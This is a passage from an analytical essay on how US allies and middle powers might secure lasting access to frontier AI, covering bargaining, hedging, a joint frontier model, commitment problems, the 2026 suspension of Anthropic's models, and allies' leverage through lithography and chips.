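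The plan has two stages. In the first, allies keep as much economic and military weight as they can while AI improves. They host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies, support American foreign policy, and use so much American AI that cutting them off would be expensive. They also build factories and robots, which become more useful as AI improves. Forethought thinks this stage might be enough, because AI creates value only in combination with assets such as factories, expertise and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. In the second stage, as a safeguard in case they fall far behind anyway, allies would demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to crush other countries.

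Forethought wants allies to be willing to turn to China if Washington denies them access, and even to send China the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to the United States. This would give them a fallback if a deal fails. Forethought admits that the idea is far outside current politics. The threat would also be hard to make credible. Taiwan could hardly threaten to send chips to the country that claims its territory, and Japan relies on American forces to deter China. A European government could make the threat more convincingly, but it would gain rather little from switching, because China has little compute to spare and Europeans can already download its open models. The threat would therefore work mainly by hurting the United States.

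### The objection that bargaining deepens dependence

Leicht has since proposed a partnership in which American AI companies supply models and European manufacturers supply industrial data and expertise. Governments would subsidise joint ventures and relax rules on industrial data. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra calls this "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She also rejects the term "middle power", which in her view casts Europe as inferior before bargaining begins.

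In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), Caffarra argues that after the deal, a manufacturer would find it very hard to leave its AI supplier. A model that helps to run a factory has to take in the factory's processes, trade secrets, contracts, prices and correspondence, and it probably runs on computing power bundled with the model. Profits go to whoever has the better alternatives, so the AI company can demand a growing share. Caffarra adds that a contract would not prevent this, because contracts rarely survive long changes in circumstances. She points to European firms that built businesses on American app stores and search engines. They expected fair terms because an app store needs apps, but there were only two stores for 2 million apps.

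The ministry in the earlier example had the same problem, because its supplier could charge more once switching became costly. A manufacturer is worse off, since its supplier may also know its profit margins.

The bargainers reply that each side would depend on the other. In Caffarra's summary of Leicht's position, American companies would not want to break the bargain because they need places to build data centres and want a share of Europe's industrial growth. The industrial data would also stay on local machines. Forethought adds that several AI companies sell similar products and may compete on price. These points have some force, because a maker of precision turbines is much harder to replace than one app among 2 million. But an AI company that loses one manufacturer still has thousands of other customers, while the manufacturer's production line may depend on a single model. The bargainers'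 argument is strongest for manufacturers that negotiate together and keep a second model ready.

Caffarra proposes that Europe build its own computing infrastructure and use open-weight models more. That would suit a factory that needs a cheap, adaptable model more than the best one. It would do less for a government that needs the newest model to defend its networks, the case that worries Leicht most.

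### Keeping more than one supplier

A country can also limit the damage any one supplier could do. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, all accepting some dependence on American and Chinese technology.

A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain until others find it hard to replace. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of Vietnam, which wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 percent to 8 percent in ten years. A country can instead align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when its main AI company removed Huawei equipment and Washington later approved chip exports to it. It can share sovereignty by pooling resources with others, as Germany would if it helped to pay for a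 European data centre. Or it can hedge by using AI from several countries. Brookings notes that Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and its Chinese counterpart, WAICO. Chatham House accepts that none of these four strategies guarantees full sovereignty.

Hedging depends on the great powers tolerating it. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI opportunity. The draft warns that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it. Brookings points out that the draft never mentions China, so the wording could also cover a project that middle powers set up among themselves.

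Brookings wants middle powers to pursue what it calls modular sovereignty. Countries would keep control of some parts of their AI systems and accept dependence in others. They would also insist on portability, the ability to move their data and software to another supplier. Governments would share the cost of things that need scale, such as large training runs, and each country would control how it used the results. A hospital using an American model, for example, could switch to a Korean or open-weight one if Washington cut it off. The hospital would probably get worse answers for a while, but it could keep using AI.

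The plan concentrates on AI in factories, robots and infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant. China is strong there, with 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing on price. It recommends focusing on power grids, hospitals and ports, whose operators may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is. Governments would create the market by committing part of their purchasing. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases. A company with firm public orders can borrow against them.

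Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors including MUFG Bank, is already developing models for robots and industry. But it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still interfere with it.

Modular sovereignty is also expensive. Brookings expects it to require several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Its main advantage over building a frontier model is that governments can do it in parts. For example, a port that can change suppliers benefits even if the joint training runs never happen.

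Brookings disagrees with Forethought about threats. It wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to make their importance to American chip production more visible, but not to use it as pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. This is prudent, but it leaves the coalition relying on American restraint while it cannot yet do without American chips.

### Building a frontier model together

If the best models give a decisive advantage and the United States cannot be trusted to share them, neither bargaining nor hedging is enough. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the Fable suspension, estimates that a group of democracies would then have to spend about $500 billion over four years.

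| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with data centres | $275–300bn |
| Compensation and subsidies to limit political opposition | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Buying roughly half of the members' existing AI sector | $25bn |
| Rented compute and repurposed public supercomputers | $25bn |
| Electricity and improvements to the grid | $13bn |
| Use of foreign coding agents for 18 months | $3bn |

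These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht bases the number of chips on the computing power that one major American AI company already plans to build, and assumes that the project would need less computing power for serving customers and perhaps more for research. The chips would use 5 to 6 gigawatts, slightly more than the planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

Leicht claims only that the estimate is the right order of magnitude, and some details are loose. For example, the staff budget includes about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers earning $5 million to $8 million a year, but their pay would total less than $5 billion over four years. The error hardly matters, because chips and data centres make up more than half the total. Delay would affect the total much more. Reed reports that Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months governments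 wait, so a project launched in December 2026 would cost around $600 billion, and one launched in June 2028 around $900 billion.

The members could afford the project. Leicht thinks the most likely members are the European Union, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they value their ties to Washington too much. The project would hire researchers from American companies, partly for their knowledge of training methods. With luck, it might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch.

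Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no business case, since it is unclear who would buy the model when American companies already have the customers. The members could require their governments to use it, but that would hurt their economies if the model were worse.

The project would also depend on the United States, even though it aims to end that dependence. It would need Nvidia's chips, which Washington can block with export controls, and American coding agents. AI already does much of the work at leading AI companies, so researchers without good agents would fall further behind every month. A US government that considered Fable 5 too dangerous for foreigners would have little reason to supply the chips and agents needed to build a similar model.

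Washington could also retaliate outside AI, with tariffs or by reducing intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine. It could offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving the coalition. Leicht proposes that the coalition defend itself by threatening America's supplies of lithography machines and raw materials, and of memory chips if East Asian countries join, in the hope that Nvidia would lobby for the project to protect its own business. But a country that uses this leverage to protect the project cannot also use it to bargain for access.

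A cheaper option is a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, but this helps little if the danger is being a few months behind. Fast followers also learn partly by studying the leaders' models, which becomes difficult if the leaders stop releasing them. Leicht argues that if access remains open, importing American models is cheaper than making worse ones. This case against fast followers seems too strong, because a slightly worse model would still be valuable during a cutoff, and Leicht concedes that followers weaken American leverage a bit.

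Others are more hopeful. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that European and other mid-sized economies could probably pool enough compute to produce frontier models within the next few years, but would probably need significantly more investment to keep up afterwards. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj worries that the $500 billion figure could become an excuse for doing nothing.

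No group of governments appears to have funded a joint frontier model by early December 2026. The closest project is the European Union's plan for AI gigafactories, which are large shared data centres. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them. It offers up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU, and aims to raise at least €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion would be about $35 billion, or 7 percent of Leicht's estimate. The first sites should open around mid-2028. The plan pays for compute but doesn't commit anyone to train a frontier model on it.

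### What is left for a small ally

A Baltic state with no bottleneck and little capital can use only parts of these plans. It cannot threaten to redirect chips to China, and a threat to change sides would be reckless for a country that relies on American troops. It has too little money to buy influence over AI companies. It could try to specialise, but that is slow. Even Vietnam, with its large manufacturing base, has set a ten-year target.

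Trading compute for access looks more promising because a foreign company would pay for the data centre, but supplying the electricity would be difficult. Estonia uses about 8 terawatt-hours a year, an average of less than one gigawatt, so the data centre Leicht has in mind would roughly double the country's consumption. Norway, with its large hydroelectric supply, is much better placed. Estonia could host a smaller data centre, but that would give an AI company less reason to promise anything in return.

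The Baltic states can share sovereignty because they belong to the European Union, though Brookings would give members rights in proportion to their contributions. They can take part in building only in a limited sense. Under Leicht's plan, countries outside the core coalition could pay for guaranteed access one level below that of full members, without full voting rights. A small state might accept those terms, but no such project exists.

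The remaining option is to align with Washington, as these states mostly have already, and make good use of whatever AI they can buy. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This takes administrative skill more than capital, so a small state may do it faster than Germany. But it brings them no leverage, and it makes losing access to frontier AI more painful. The cheapest protection is to stay able to switch models. An Estonian tax office that keeps its data in standard formats and regularly tests its software on an open-weight model would get worse results after a cutoff, but it could still collect taxes.

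## Can a great power's promise of access be trusted?

Aligning with Washington makes sense for a small ally only if its access to American AI lasts. The United States may intend to provide access and still have reason to stop in a few years, once it is stronger and needs the ally less. The same commitment problem leads the weaker state in Stafford and Trager's model to race instead of accepting payments.

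### Why a stronger state cannot bind itself

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and a settlement could leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to respect a settlement once it has more power.

Suppose, for example, that two states dispute territory that yields 1 a year, and each values the next year at 90 percent of the current one, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. A war reduces each side's payoff by 1. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 percent chance in any later year.

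If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and the rising state 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. A permanent split of 65 percent to 35 would give them 6.5 and 3.5, so both would prefer it to war. But next year a war would be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the declining state, so the rising state could demand 70 percent of the territory and get it. Even if the declining state kept everything in the first year, it would end up with 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. It therefore fights now, although both states would do better under the permanent split.

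This can happen even when the rising state is neither greedy nor dishonest and the two sides understand each other. Fearon argues that the distrust arises because no authority can hold the stronger state to its word. The decades of friendship that allies often cite in reply to doubts about American promises make a broken promise less likely, but they do not remove the temptation to break one.

The size and speed of the change are crucial. If the rising state's chance of winning grew only from 30 to 34 percent, the declining state could get slightly more by waiting than by fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power were the common cause of three kinds of conflict that Fearon had described separately. If AI improves at an ordinary pace, the United States will still need Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory in five years, and it could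 lose access to both by breaking its promises. If automated research lets the United States pull far ahead within a year or two, it may soon stop needing either.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to rival states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. For an ally, the equivalent of fighting is turning down the deal and keeping its money and bargaining power for other uses.

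Suppose an ally spends 9 on data centres and policy changes in return for access worth 6 in each of two periods. It must spend the full 9 at the start and cannot recover it.

| What happens in the second period | Ally's total |
|---|---|
| Access continues on the same terms | 6 + 6 − 9 = 3 |
| Access ends | 6 − 9 = −3 |
| Access continues, but the great power demands new concessions worth 4 | 6 + 6 − 4 − 9 = −1 |
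| Access ends, but the ally can use an open-weight model worth 4 | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 |

If the only question is whether access continues, the ally breaks even at a 50 percent chance of renewal, since 6 + 0.5 × 6 − 9 = 0. If the chance is lower, it should refuse. The great power then loses too, because it gets neither the data centres nor the policy changes. It would benefit from a way to bind itself to continuing access.

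The great power could also demand new concessions, which is a subtler danger than a cutoff. Once the ally has spent the 9, it will accept any demand worth less than 6, because it would still be better off than without access. The great power can therefore take back everything the ally hoped to gain without cutting off access. An open-weight model worth 4 would limit such demands to 2, the frontier premium, and leave the ally at least 1 ahead whatever the great power did. The ally could also spread its spending over stages, as Abu Dhabi does with its matching investments. If it spent 4.5 in each period, it would be ahead after the first and could stop there. But half a data centre is not much use, and a government that has already removed its Chinese telephone equipment can no longer hold back part of that concession.

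### The suspension of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited group of companies and agencies so they could repair their own systems. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, it offered the European Union access, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic also released Fable 5 to the public, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards.

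On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic shut both models down for every customer. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after being offered it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

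The government cited national security as its reason. It believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it feared that hostile actors could use the model for attacks. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes official concern about military intelligence services in China and Russia. It also reports that experts think Mythos models could greatly speed up attacks on banks, whose computer systems are often decades old and closely connected. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

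Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the order gave no details of the concern. The company said the evidence it had seen showed only things that other public models could also do. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules.

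This dispute is hard to judge from outside. The government had grounds for caution, since Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public and conceded that someone would probably find a general way around safeguards like Fable's eventually. Officials may also have known things they could not put in a letter. But American users could exploit the same weaknesses as foreign users, and an ally that receives no detailed reasons cannot tell whether it will lose access to the next model too.

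Access returned first to Americans. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it had delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 and would give it only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company thought best.

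The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms were between Washington and Anthropic, and gave the European Union no right to Mythos. Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before offering the model to foreign partners.

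Washington's influence over access continued after the order ended. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their restricted models, although the White House called participation voluntary. In August, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration would show its new framework for testing advanced models only to participating companies. Allies would have to guess at the rules. The G7 had meanwhile discussed access for "trusted partners".

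In the June suspension, the United States acted on a new fear about a model. It had not become much stronger since April and made no new demand on its allies, so the case does not quite fit the problem Fearon described. An ally estimating its chance of renewal has to consider both dangers, which have different remedies. Clear rules would make sudden orders rarer but would do little to restrain a country that no longer needed its allies.

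The loss of access to Fable 5 was also temporary, lasting 19 days. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to get the order lifted, and so did its American customers, who had lost the models too. Pressure from American customers may be missing next time if developers can tell foreigners from Americans and cut off only the foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

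### The British testing episode

Britain had better grounds than most allies to expect access. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models for dangerous capabilities, and American companies had voluntarily let it test their models before release. In September 2025 the American standards agency reported that the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and would continue to cooperate (NIST, 2025). The British institute also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

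A year later the arrangement broke down. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and, for the first time, had left the British institute out of testing before release. On 24 September Politico revealed the likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

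American officials wanted to secure their own country's systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes one official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with Britain's part in testing Fable 5, unless American officials had seen that model first. Securing American systems first is a reasonable aim, because if a new model can find a flaw in an American power grid, Washington will want to repair it before anyone else learns of it. But the request delayed an ally's testers, who were also looking for dangers that the Americans might miss.

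Weeks later, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its objection, so American developers could again give Britain models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters report, described this as a softer stance on international safety work, although neither the White House nor the companies had commented. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called it a big win for Britain. It is unclear why the administration changed its mind, so other allies cannot tell whether the same approach would work for them.

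Washington needed no law or formal order to stop the tests. Anthropic appears to have complied with a request, less than three months after the government reserved the right to restrict its models again. Britain had no grounds for appeal because it had never had a right to test. If a similar request halted testing by a smaller ally with no respected testing institute, the halt might attract much less attention and last longer.

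### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain had lost access to an American technology before, and that time it took more than a decade to recover it. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in working out how to build an atomic bomb. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British showed little enthusiasm, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Within a year the American programme had expanded enormously, while Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, had warned that its early research was "a dwindling asset", and the Americans were now reluctant to collaborate.

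The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 brought British scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. It also required each country to get the other's consent before using the bomb. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to continue full collaboration after the war until both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt told no one in his government, and the accord was never carried out.

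Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which ended the cooperation. Anyone who passed on restricted data could face the death penalty. As the UK Defence Journal notes, the Act effectively confirmed that the Quebec Agreement had bound only the Roosevelt administration. Congress had not approved the agreement, and few members could have known they were breaking a promise.

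Britain still had bargaining power because the Quebec Agreement's consent clause embarrassed Washington, and because Britain was receiving half of the uranium shipped from the Congo while the American programme was short of it. Under a new arrangement, Britain gave up the clause and let the United States have more uranium in return for technical information. By 1949, when Britain pressed for full collaboration, the Americans already had what they wanted. This resembles the example of the ally that makes its concessions first and then loses access in the second period.

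But American officials also had serious security concerns. In February 1950 Britain exposed Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy, which ended whatever small chance there was of a joint programme. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected to Moscow the following year.

The British government secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958 finally restored nuclear cooperation with the United States. Britain's own weapons were an important reason, because they left the United States with fewer secrets to protect and made Britain a more useful partner. The revised American law also allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own.

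Factors other than Britain's bomb also helped. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, which made Americans feel suddenly vulnerable. President Eisenhower already considered the McMahon Act a mistake, and Baylis reports that many American scientists, officials and politicians worked with their British counterparts to get it repealed. Britain might have waited longer for access under another president, even with a bomb.

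The history is discouraging for an ally that wants frontier AI. Britain needed nearly six years to test a weapon and almost six more to get the agreement, whereas an AI model can fall behind the frontier in months. Britain could also store a working bomb, but an ally would have to keep building new models to remain useful.

### What might bind a great power

A contract is the simplest device. Besides the equal access that Leicht proposes, an AI company could promise notice before any change and compensation if it withdrew access. In the earlier example, compensation of 3 would cover the ally's whole loss if access ended after one period. However, an export control order overrides a company's promise, and most companies would refuse to insure customers against the company's own government or would charge heavily to do so. No court could reliably enforce a contract with Washington itself. The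 Quebec Agreement, a promise between heads of government, lasted only about three years.

A statute would bind more officials than a contract would. It could require the government to give reasons, set a deadline for each review and let allies or companies appeal. The United States has no such law. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complained in August about the lack of a "statutory, predictable process" for judging the security of frontier models, TechCentral.ie reported. Such a law would probably have helped in June, because officials would have had to explain themselves. It would still need an exception for emergencies, which a president could use too freely. Congress could also change the law. The McMahon Act was a statute, so even a sympathetic president could not simply restore what it had taken away.

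An American AI company with data centres in an allied country would have a reason to lobby for its host, and Forethought thinks such data centres would also strengthen AI companies when they bargain with the American government. But hosting the servers gives the ally no legal protection. The June order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, so a Norwegian would have lost access to Fable 5 even if it ran in Norway. The host could seize the building and the chips, though the company might have deleted the model by then. The threat of seizure gives the ally leverage if an American company financed the data centre. If the ally financed it, that money is part of the 9 it cannot get back.

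Forethought mentions a more drastic version, in which the United States would let allies install kill switches on data centres in America, which they could use to destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access. Breaking the promise would then carry a heavy penalty, but it is difficult to imagine an American government accepting the arrangement, or a Baltic government carrying out the threat against the country that defends it. Forethought expects the idea to become relevant only much later, once governments take superintelligence seriously.

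Allies could also buy large stakes in AI companies in return for guarantees of access. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so even 1 percent would cost nearly $10 billion. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could afford that, but Estonia could not. Shareholders can press a company to resist restrictions, but they cannot make it disobey the law. A stake would still give an ally some of the profits from AI if it lost access. However, an order that cut off foreign customers would probably also lower the value of the shares, just when the ally needed the compensation.

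Published weights almost completely solve the problem of withdrawal, and the fallback in the earlier example shows how much that is worth. Fearon similarly suggested that a rising state may gain by transferring some of its new strength, because this reassures the declining state. But published weights guarantee access only to models already released, and a model worth 4 in one period may be worth 2 in the next. As with Kimi K3, the ally also still needs chips that Washington can refuse to sell. And the United States is very unlikely to publish a model like Mythos while it worries that foreigners might misuse it.

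The most ambitious proposal is Forethought's superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries. In the optimistic case, Washington would give up little, because it could still grow rich and defend itself, and other countries would have less reason to sabotage its data centres. Such a system could respect a country's sovereignty without supplying it with AI, so Forethought also suggests training it to keep access equal.

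Such a promise would be extremely hard to make binding. An American government that regretted it could retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one. To prevent this, Americans would have to hand political and military power permanently to an AI, which Forethought admits might seem insane to them. It would also be dangerous for everyone if the AI had unnoticed flaws. Inspectors would have to establish that no combination of people and other AI systems could ever overpower the AI that made the promise, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

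In the meantime, allies could ask for smaller commitments, such as the right to see the rules that developers write for AI systems used by the American government, and a requirement that military AI obey international law. Washington could still change those rules, but its allies would be more likely to notice. Forethought wants them to start asking now, because they will have less to bargain with as the United States pulls ahead.

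## Can an ally guarantee something in return?

The United States has its own doubts about these deals. An ally that receives a frontier model might not deliver what it promised, and even a reliable ally may supply something that Washington will not need in five years. These doubts can be enough to stop a deal. In the earlier example of a shared system, an uncertain return turned a break-even result into a loss.

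### A test for any return

A great power can judge any offer by whether it can verify that the ally has delivered, whether it could make the same thing at home or buy it elsewhere, and whether the ally could stop providing it after gaining access to the AI. What the ally offers is most secure if the great power can verify it and the ally cannot withdraw it, and most valuable if nobody else can supply it.

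Verification also benefits the ally, which can then prove that it has delivered. But the ally wants to be able to withdraw what it gives in return if it loses access, and nothing it could offer would fully satisfy both sides. If the ally pays cash in advance, Washington is satisfied but the ally has nothing left to withhold. A monthly supply of memory chips protects the ally better but exposes Washington to an embargo.

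A great power may also become able to replace the ally's supply during the deal. If it fears an embargo, it has a reason to build its own factories, and once they are running, the ally's supply is worth much less.

### What allies can offer

The market shares below are rough industry estimates for 2025.

| Asset | Main suppliers | Can the United States verify it? | Can it replace it? | Can the ally withdraw it? |
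|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), sole maker of the most advanced type; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Yes | Not for many years | New machines, parts and servicing |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue | Yes | Partly, over several years | Yes, at great risk to itself |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), about 80% | Yes | Partly, through the American firm Micron | Yes |
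| Chip materials | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and other Japanese firms, about 90% of photoresist, a light-sensitive coating | Yes | Slowly | Yes, with quick effect |
| Electricity and sites | Canada, France, Norway, the Gulf states | Yes | Yes | Yes, but at a cost to its reputation |
| Capital | Gulf and Norwegian state funds, Japanese investors | Once paid | Mostly | Future payments only |
| Industrial data | Germany, Japan, Israel, Singapore | With difficulty | Unclear | New data only |
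| Skilled researchers | Britain, Canada | Yes | Mostly | Hardly |

Lithography is the strongest candidate for something an ally could guarantee in return. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 percent of the market for the main lithography machines in 2019. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines required for the most advanced chips. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, most industry experts think China could need another decade to build a fully working EUV machine.

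EUV machines are also easy to count. ASML has made 340 of them, says it knows where each one is, and monitors them online. Yet in mid-2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that one might have reached China. ASML denied it, and Washington has published no evidence. The Economist reports that many experts think it very unlikely that ASML shipped a whole machine to China, but that some believe components could have got there through suppliers. Most other promises will be harder to verify than the location of a machine this large and closely watched.

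Taiwan's factories are nearly as hard to replace. Because Taiwan depends on American protection, Washington has more reason to fear a Chinese blockade than a Taiwanese embargo. South Korea's position in memory chips is slightly weaker because Micron, an American company, also makes them, although it could not quickly make enough for everyone.

Japan's materials would probably give it the fastest leverage, since chip factories need constant deliveries of them. But Japan could lose this leverage by using it. When it tightened controls on three chemicals sold to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies and their government began funding other sources.

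An ally can reliably offer electricity or capital, because Washington can see a data centre running or money arriving, as in the Gulf deals. But these give the ally little power later, since many countries could provide either. Industrial data is harder to trade because an American company cannot judge a German factory's records without seeing them, and once it has a copy it has less reason to pay. Governments also have little control over where researchers work. Belfield suggests that Britain and Canada could contribute AI talent to an American-led project, but a British researcher can already take a job in San Francisco, and the British government could not order that person home.

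Most countries hold too little of any of these assets to matter much to Washington. This is true of American allies such as Latvia, Albania and North Macedonia, and of many poorer countries outside any alliance. They can mainly promise to adopt certain policies, such as enforcing export controls, which a later government can reverse. Compliance is also hard to verify, because Washington can read a new Latvian law but cannot easily tell how thoroughly customs officers apply it.

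*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best systems stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. That seems right for the first few years. But rapid progress could also help American engineers design around a foreign supplier, so an ally with a chokepoint may have great leverage only for a short time. Leicht, like Forethought, advises middle powers to negotiate early.

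### Why the side that invests first loses power

Bargaining power can also shift once one side has made an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, because the other side can then demand better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In the earlier example, the ally that spent 9 at the start faced it too.

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how this happened to multinational companies, especially in mining and oil. A government that wanted a copper mine offered a foreign company generous terms, because the company could still go elsewhere. Once the company had paid for the mine and shown that it was profitable, the government could raise taxes or take the mine over. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines in 1971.

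A data centre on allied soil puts an American company in a similar position. Suppose it costs $10 billion to build and will earn $15 billion after running costs. Before construction, the host government can demand at most $5 billion in taxes and fees, because the company would not build at a loss. If the company could later recover $5 billion by moving or selling the chips, the host could demand up to $10 billion before the company would be better off leaving. A mine with the same costs and earnings cannot be moved, so the host could demand up to the full $15 billion.

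The host country's advantage fades as the chips age, because it will want the company to install new ones. Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that foreign companies' bargaining positions did not inevitably weaken after they invested in manufacturing, as they did in mining and oil. A company that keeps bringing in new technology can threaten to withhold it. AI companies fit this pattern well, so Norway would have less power over an American data centre than Chile had over a mine.

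TSMC's move into the United States shows that hold-up can expose both sides. In March 2025 the company raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. It cannot ship those factories back to Taiwan if Washington imposes new conditions, and each one makes the factories in Taiwan a little easier to replace. But Washington has committed billions of dollars in subsidies, American chip designers will plan around the Arizona plants, and those plants need Taiwanese engineers and new production methods to stay competitive. Belfield noted in 2024 that TSMC planned to keep its most advanced capacity in Taiwan. If it does, Taiwan will lose some leverage over today's chips but keep more over the next generation. Washington may, however, keep asking for newer factories until Taiwan has little left to withhold.

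A government that uses this kind of power may also control only part of a business. In September 2025 the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, to stop it from moving operations to China. China blocked Nexperia's exports from China, and carmakers around the world faced shortages within weeks (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

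### What the Netherlands got for its lithography controls

The Netherlands should be one of the allies best placed to offer something in return, since ASML gives it the strongest bottleneck of all. For years the US government has wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling certain chipmaking machines to China. They have mostly agreed, but have received little resembling access to AI.

The first American request concerned EUV machines. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. The Dutch government then declined to renew ASML's export licence for China before the company had shipped any EUV machines there.

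Washington asked for more after it restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The restrictions were a gamble because they depended on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. CSIS estimated that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with help from either country. The United States therefore wanted both countries to promise not to supply substitutes and to stop selling China advanced lithography machines, including some that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). DUV is older than EUV, but Chinese companies have learned to make fairly advanced chips with it by printing a layer in several steps.

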